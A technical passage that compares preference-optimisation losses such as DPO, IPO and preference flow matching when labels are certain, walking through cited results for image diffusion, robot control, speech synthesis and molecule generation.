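e(π, x) = ‖ε − ε_π(x_t, t)‖²

Here x_t is the noisy image and ε_π is the network's prediction. The network also takes the prompt as input, but we omit it as before.

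DPO and IPO both need the log-probability of the finished image. Calculating it exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of every sequence of denoising steps that could produce the image. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how Diffusion-DPO, the standard adaptation of DPO, instead uses the denoising error as a proxy for likelihood, with a lower error taken to mean a more likely image. According to *ColorFLUX* (2026), a paper on colouring old photographs, Diffusion-DPO replaces the log-likelihood with the evidence lower bound, which never exceeds the true log-probability.

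*Di3PO* (2026) writes the policy's improvement over the reference policy on one image as:

d(x) = e(π_ref, x) − e(π, x)

The log-ratio gap then becomes:

h_t = w_t · (d(x_w) − d(x_l))

The weight w_t depends on the step. Diffusion-DPO puts τh_t into the logistic loss, and IPO instead regresses h_t to its usual target:

loss(π) = average of (h_t − 1/(2τ))²

The average now covers random steps and random noise as well as pairs.

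Preferences that are certain cause the same problem in image diffusion models as in text. Diffusion-DPO can always reduce its loss on a unanimous pair by making the policy worse at denoising the loser, because that error can grow without limit. The policy's improvement on the winner is limited, since its error cannot fall below zero. IPO stops widening the gap between winner and loser at a finite value. With either method, as with text, the policy can still become worse at denoising both images while the loss falls.

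In diffusion models, the squared loss also penalises gaps that vary from step to step, because its average over steps and noise equals the squared error of the average gap plus the variance of h_t. This keeps the average gap below 1/(2τ). *ColorFLUX* describes a version of Diffusion-DPO for newer rectified flow models, which predict a velocity instead of the noise, with weights proportional to (1 − t)² for t between 0 and 1. If the unweighted difference in errors were the same at every t, IPO with these weights would settle at an average gap of 5/9 of its target. The same τ would therefore constrain image and text models differently.

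How the developer builds the pairs also matters. *Di3PO* creates pairs of images that look alike except in the region to be improved, on the hypothesis that this makes preference learning more efficient. The errors on the shared parts largely cancel, so IPO would have to produce its whole fixed gap from the small region that differs. The same happened with translations that shared most of their words.

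### IPO on Stable Diffusion

In *When Preferences Diverge*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used IPO to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public image generator. They used Pick-a-Pic v2, a dataset of 959,000 human preferences between generated images. They mainly studied labels that most people would disagree with, and IPO appears only in a short additional experiment.

One of the paper's examples shows how misleading a single label can be. Of 25 people shown a pair of illustrations from the dataset, 18 preferred the image that the dataset records as the loser, so the recorded winner has an estimated p of 0.28. With only the pair's one label, IPO's target is 0.5/τ in favour of the recorded winner and DPO's is infinite. The 25 opinions would give targets of −0.22/τ for IPO and −0.94/τ for DPO, so both methods favour the wrong image, though IPO's error is finite.

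To deal with such labels, they developed Adaptive-DPO and then applied the same idea to IPO. Training keeps several versions of the model, consisting of the current one and running averages of earlier weights, and calculates h under each. Two numbers then measure how suspicious a pair looks:

- Disagreement, c, is 1 minus the average of σ(ρh) over the versions, where ρ is a fixed scale. It is high when the versions favour the recorded loser.
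- Instability, s, is the variance of h across the versions.

Their product, u = s · c, sets a weight and a margin for the pair:

loss = average of [1/(1 + k₁u)] · (h − Γ − 1/(2τ))², where Γ = k₂u² + c₂

This is the Adaptive-IPO loss. With k₁ = 10, the value used for Adaptive-DPO on this model, a pair with u = 0.1 gets half the weight of a pair with u = 0. The constant k₂ is negative, so a suspicious pair also gets a lower target.

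Multiplying the two measures has a drawback. If every version of the model confidently favours the recorded loser, s is close to zero, so the product u is too, and the pair keeps nearly its full weight. The product still worked to some extent, because when Zhang, Liu and colleagues reversed 20% of the labels at random, pairs with higher u were more likely to have reversed labels.

The margin could also undo IPO's main advantage. Adaptive-DPO sets c₂ according to the average score gap in each batch. If Adaptive-IPO set c₂ equal to the batch average of h, the target would rise as h rose, and the average pair would never reach it. The paper does not give the settings for the IPO runs, so it is unclear whether this happened.

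They evaluated the images with four scoring models that predict human opinion. Higher is better on all four, and the prompts come from the Pick-a-Pic validation set:

| Training | ImageReward | PickScore | Aesthetic score | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.15 | 20.58 | 5.16 | 26.02 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.16 | 21.05 | 5.31 | 26.43 |
| IPO | 0.16 | 21.09 | 5.31 | 26.48 |
| Imitating the winners | 0.31 | 20.88 | 5.40 | 26.79 |
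| Adaptive-IPO | 0.33 | 21.17 | 5.36 | 26.58 |
| Adaptive-DPO | 0.43 | 21.35 | 5.44 | 26.76 |

IPO and Diffusion-DPO scored almost the same. Imitating the winning images beat both on three of the four measures. The adaptive version improved IPO on every measure but improved DPO more. The paper reports no error bars, so the smallest differences may be noise.

These results show that IPO can train an image generator about as well as DPO, but they don't test the reason for using it. A test would require training with several values of τ and measuring how far each policy moved from the reference policy. Diffusion-DPO was also probably far from its limit, since its 12,000 steps of 128 pairs each made only about 1.6 passes through the data.

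The experiments with reversed labels do not show runaway scores either. Diffusion-DPO's ImageReward fell from 0.16 with no labels reversed to 0.05 with 10% reversed, 0.00 with 20% and −0.05 with 30%. Even at the start of training, when every gap is zero, reversing 20% of labels cancels 40% of the average push towards the better images. This loss of signal could explain much of the decline. Zhang, Liu and colleagues did not repeat the test with IPO.

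### Preference flow matching

*Preference Alignment with Flow Matching* (2024) presents preference flow matching (PFM), another method with a limited gain. PFM leaves the reference policy unchanged and trains a second network to turn worse outputs into better ones. It therefore works with a model that developers can use but not modify.

The second network learns a velocity for every point in the space of outputs. Training repeats four steps:

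1. Draw a pair, with loser y_l and winner y_w.
2. Pick a random time t between 0 and 1.
3. Take the point t · y_w + (1 − t) · y_l, and add a little noise.
4. Train the network to predict the direction y_w − y_l at that point and time.

PFM generates an output by drawing a sample from the reference policy and moving it along the learned velocities from t = 0 to t = 1.

Ideally, the results follow the distribution of winners in the data. If both outputs in each pair come from π_ref, this distribution is:

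π_win(y) = 2 · π_ref(y) · W(y)

W(y) is the output's win rate against π_ref, and the factor of 2 appears because the average win rate is one half. Sampling from π_win is the same as drawing two outputs from the reference policy and keeping the one a judge prefers.

The paper proves that π_win maximises:

average of log W(y) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This follows from the exact solution used throughout, with log W(y) as the reward and τ = 1, because exp(log W(y)) is W(y). A win rate cannot exceed 1, so the reward cannot exceed 0. An output that always wins therefore has a finite reward, and its probability can at most double. The KL divergence from π_ref is at most log 2, or about 0.69.

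In the case of two equally likely outputs, the methods give the better one these probabilities:

| p | DPO, τ = 1 | IPO, τ = 1 | PFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.574 | 0.650 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.620 | 0.745 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.622 | 0.750 |

Like IPO, PFM barely distinguishes between p = 0.99 and p = 1. PFM takes the logarithm after averaging over opponents, so its objective is not ΨPO with Ψ = log, which would average the logarithms and give minus infinity to any output certain to lose to even one opponent. PFM's reward has no lower limit, unlike IPO's, so an output with a win rate near zero gets almost no probability.

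PFM has no adjustable τ. To move further from the reference policy, a developer collects preferences on the improved outputs and trains again. If there are two outputs and one is always preferred, each round squares the probability of the other, so the preferred output's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.75, then 0.94, then 0.996. The limited gain in each round protects against collapse in that round, but the policy can still collapse over many rounds.

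Repeated rounds do not always converge to a uniform distribution over the outputs with the highest win rate against π_ref, although the paper claims they do. In the earlier example, A beats B and C with probability 0.6, and B beats C with probability 0.95. Starting from equal probabilities, B has the highest win rate. But as C becomes less likely, A overtakes B in the third round and eventually takes all the probability. The limit need not be uniform either. If the two best outputs are equally good and the reference policy makes one nine times as likely as the other, every round preserves that ratio.

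### Points in a plane and handwritten digits

The paper first tests PFM on points in a plane. The true reward has eight peaks, and a simple reference policy generates the points. Researchers can plot the learned reward across the whole plane, including where there are no data.

The separate reward model learned high scores in regions without data. The RLHF policy moved into those regions and diverged, even with a KL penalty of τ = 1. DPO also failed to learn the right preferences, while PFM stayed close to the distribution of winning points. This is a counterexample to the idea that underfitting reliably protects RLHF, but it involves wrong scores in regions without data rather than infinite scores on recorded pairs.

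This test did not include IPO. As in the earlier example of a policy that learned to favour formality, IPO would probably limit how far a wrong extrapolation moves the policy, but it would not correct the extrapolation.

The second test used MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. The reference policy was a generative adversarial network (GAN) that drew a requested digit, and a classifier's confidence in the right digit determined the preferences. PFM produced better images than RLHF and DPO, and after two rounds its images matched the preferences almost perfectly. DPO collapsed when τ was small.

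A collapse at small τ is weak evidence for the argument behind IPO, because every method with a KL penalty, including IPO, should move far from the reference policy when the penalty is weak. The predicted failure is that DPO collapses even when τ is *large*. DPO also needs the probability of each image, which a GAN does not provide, and the paper does not explain how this was handled in its DPO runs.

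### Simulated and real robots

The paper's largest test uses four simulated robots from D4RL, a benchmark for learning control from recorded data. Each robot has three datasets, recorded from random, medium and expert behaviour. The reference policy imitates the recordings. Each preference pair consists of two ten-step sequences of actions from the same starting point. The sequence with the higher true reward is always labelled as preferred, so the labels are certain. The test uses 1,000 pairs for each dataset.

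The scores below are averages over the four robots, and higher is better:

| Recorded behaviour | Reference policy | DPO | PFM | Imitating the winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.62 | 9.60 | 10.84 | 8.79 |
| Medium | 61.08 | 66.13 | 67.89 | 61.05 |
| Expert | 109.19 | 111.75 | 110.58 | 38.06 |
| All | 59.97 | 62.49 | 63.10 | 35.97 |

PFM's overall lead over DPO is only 0.61 points, and DPO did better on expert data. On individual tasks, results often varied by several points between random seeds. DPO also improved on the reference policy overall, even though the labels were certain. The researchers tried values of τ from 0.01 to 100 for DPO and reported only the best, so the table does not show whether a larger τ kept the policy closer to the reference.

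They also examined one episode in which a DPO-trained robot failed and found that its implicit reward overestimated some actions. This fits the theory, but a single episode cannot show how often such errors occur.

PFM's weakness on expert data comes from how it generates outputs. Its network learns only from paths that start from losing outputs, but in use it starts from the reference policy's outputs, which may already be very good. The paper's guarantee for this shortcut assumes that preferences are not deterministic. If an output always wins, the network has no training paths that start from it. On one robot, starting from true losers instead raised the average score from 60.9 to 63.9. Choosing the better of two sequences by its true reward scored 62.4, but a developer would not normally know that reward.

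None of these tests included IPO as a baseline. The paper discusses IPO as related work and describes its objective as bounded when preferences are certain. PFM's results therefore support limited gains in general, but they don't show whether IPO would have done as well. PFM also differs from DPO in its network, training data and way of generating outputs, so the form of the objective may not explain its results.

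Work on physical robots has used the Bradley-Terry loss with similar labels. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, trained a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions. They ranked its attempts at each task with a formula that combines success, estimated costs and the attempt's likelihood under the model, then paired every attempt in the top group with every attempt in the bottom group. Within one round, the top group wins every comparison with the bottom group, which violates Ford's condition for finite scores.

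The resulting policy nevertheless succeeded in 50.3% of 300 trials on 30 real tasks, compared with 39.3% for a version of DPO that judged individual steps and 32.3% for imitation alone. The results favour judging whole attempts over judging steps, but they provide no evidence about IPO because both preference methods use the logistic loss.

### Speech with certain labels

Developers of speech synthesisers can label pairs automatically by transcribing each clip with a speech recogniser and comparing the transcript with the intended text. *JoyVoice* (2025), a speech system from the Chinese retailer JD.com, uses this method. Its developers generate several clips of the same text and pair each clip that has no transcription errors, as the winner, with each clip that has at least one. Four error-free clips and six with errors would give 24 pairs.

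The labels have the same structure as those in *GRAPE*, so adding more such pairs would not make the Bradley-Terry scores finite. A clip with one wrong character also loses as certainly as one of complete gibberish. IPO would avoid the infinite scores but would still treat these two clips alike, because it has a single target.

After the developers trained with the DPO loss, the character error rate on Chinese fell from 1.13% to 0.73%, and on a set of difficult sentences from 6.07% to 5.56%. The word error rate on English fell from 1.75% to 1.45%. Similarity to the intended speaker's voice did not decline. DPO therefore helped even though the labels were certain, but nobody tested whether IPO would have done better.

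Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) provide more detailed measurements in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* They trained CosyVoice, a 300-million-parameter speech model, on pairs in which "expert" speech was always preferred to the model's own output for the same text. In one set of runs, the expert speech came from human recordings. A fixed rule again made every label certain, but the winners were not always better. CosyVoice learns from recordings only after converting them into its own speech tokens, and this conversion removed most of the recordings' advantage in intelligibility.

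Vu and colleagues compared DPO with three other losses at two values of τ. WPO is DPO with a different weight for each pair. APO-zero and NCA act on the winner's and loser's scores separately instead of only on their difference. The table gives the word error rate on one test set, followed by the average change in log-probability per token for expert speech and for the original model's speech. The last column is the difference between these changes, which approximates the log-ratio gap per token:

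| Loss | τ | Word error rate | Expert speech | Original model's speech | Gap per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.87% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 4.59% | −0.35 | −1.45 | 1.10 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 29.78% | −3.47 | −22.30 | 18.83 |
| WPO | 0.1 | 4.81% | −0.30 | −1.19 | 0.90 |
| WPO | 0.01 | 25.57% | −3.47 | −8.45 | 4.98 |
| APO-zero | 0.1 | 3.73% | +0.08 | −0.52 | 0.60 |
| APO-zero | 0.01 | 3.77% | +0.06 | −9.24 | 9.30 |
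| NCA | 0.1 | 3.76% | +0.03 | −0.42 | 0.45 |
| NCA | 0.01 | 3.67% | +0.06 | −7.08 | 7.14 |

DPO's gap was already very large at τ = 0.1. If the loss sums log-probabilities over tokens, as standard DPO does, the total gap between two 200-token clips would be about 220, compared with IPO's target of 5 at the same τ. The complete failure still did not occur, because raising τ from 0.01 to 0.1 made DPO's gap 17 times smaller.

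A large gap did not always mean bad speech. At τ = 0.01, APO-zero's gap was nearly twice WPO's, but its error rate was about one seventh of WPO's. The losses that damaged speech also made expert speech less likely, whereas APO-zero and NCA made it slightly more likely. IPO limits the gap but does not keep the winner's probability from falling, so its finite target might not have protected speech quality here.

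A fall in the winner's probability did not always mean more errors. When Vu and colleagues used speech from a stronger synthesiser as the expert, DPO at τ = 0.1 lowered the error rate from 3.87% to 3.27%, although it again made the expert speech less likely. The quality of the winners may matter as much as the loss. All these figures come from English speech. Vu and colleagues cite IPO but did not train with it.

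### Molecules that pass or fail

Chemists can write a molecule as a string of characters, so a language model can learn to propose new molecules. In *Preference Optimization for Molecular Language Models*, Park, Sahni and colleagues (2023) trained two such models, a transformer and an older type of recurrent network, with DPO. They sampled 100,000 molecules from each model and used a program to label each one as good or bad, so a good molecule was always preferred to a bad one.

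In one experiment, a good molecule had to pass a set of chemical filters, for example on its weight and on reactive parts. In the other, a classifier had to predict that it would act on EGFR, a protein involved in cancer. The results for the transformer were:

| Measure | Filters, before | Filters, after DPO | Activity, before | Activity, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good molecules | 51.7% | 92.7% | 9.0% | 79.0% |
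| Valid strings | 99.5% | 99.4% | 93.9% | 87.1% |
| Unique among valid strings | 99.5% | 99.2% | 92.7% | 76.3% |
| Internal diversity | 0.856 | 0.847 | 0.864 | 0.799 |

DPO greatly increased the share of good molecules in both experiments. Diversity barely changed in the filter experiment but fell noticeably in the predicted-activity experiment. The recurrent network showed the same pattern, though its diversity fell less in the activity experiment. Park and colleagues suggest that DPO may reduce diversity when the data contain too few good examples.

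This loss of diversity is not clear evidence of overfitting, because even a perfect policy, which produced only good molecules and kept their relative probabilities unchanged, would produce a narrower range. Its KL divergence from the reference policy would be 0.66 with the filters and 2.4 with predicted activity, where the figure is higher because only 9% of the original molecules qualify. It would also be more likely to repeat molecules, because it would sample from a smaller set. The fall in valid strings is a clearer sign of damage, because a perfect policy would produce no invalid strings.

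We can calculate what IPO's best policy would do with the same labels. Assume that pairs come from the reference policy and that two molecules with the same label are equally likely to win. Good and bad molecules then differ in win rate by exactly 0.5, however rare the good ones are. IPO multiplies the odds of a good molecule by exp(0.5/τ), which gives these shares:

| τ | Good molecules, filters | Good molecules, activity |
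|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 93% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 94% |

At τ = 0.2, IPO would match DPO's result on the filters but fall well short on activity, where reaching DPO's 79% would take a τ of about 0.14. IPO would let the developer choose any point between the original range of molecules and only good ones. But in the filter experiment the labels are correct by definition, and a chemist may want every molecule to pass. Restraint makes more sense for predicted activity, because the classifier was wrong on about 5% of the test molecules and may be less reliable on new ones.

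Park and colleagues trained for 80 passes through the data, far more than is usual for language models, so their runs had more time than most to approach DPO's limit. They did not report results at different values of τ, which would have shown whether the KL penalty still had an effect.
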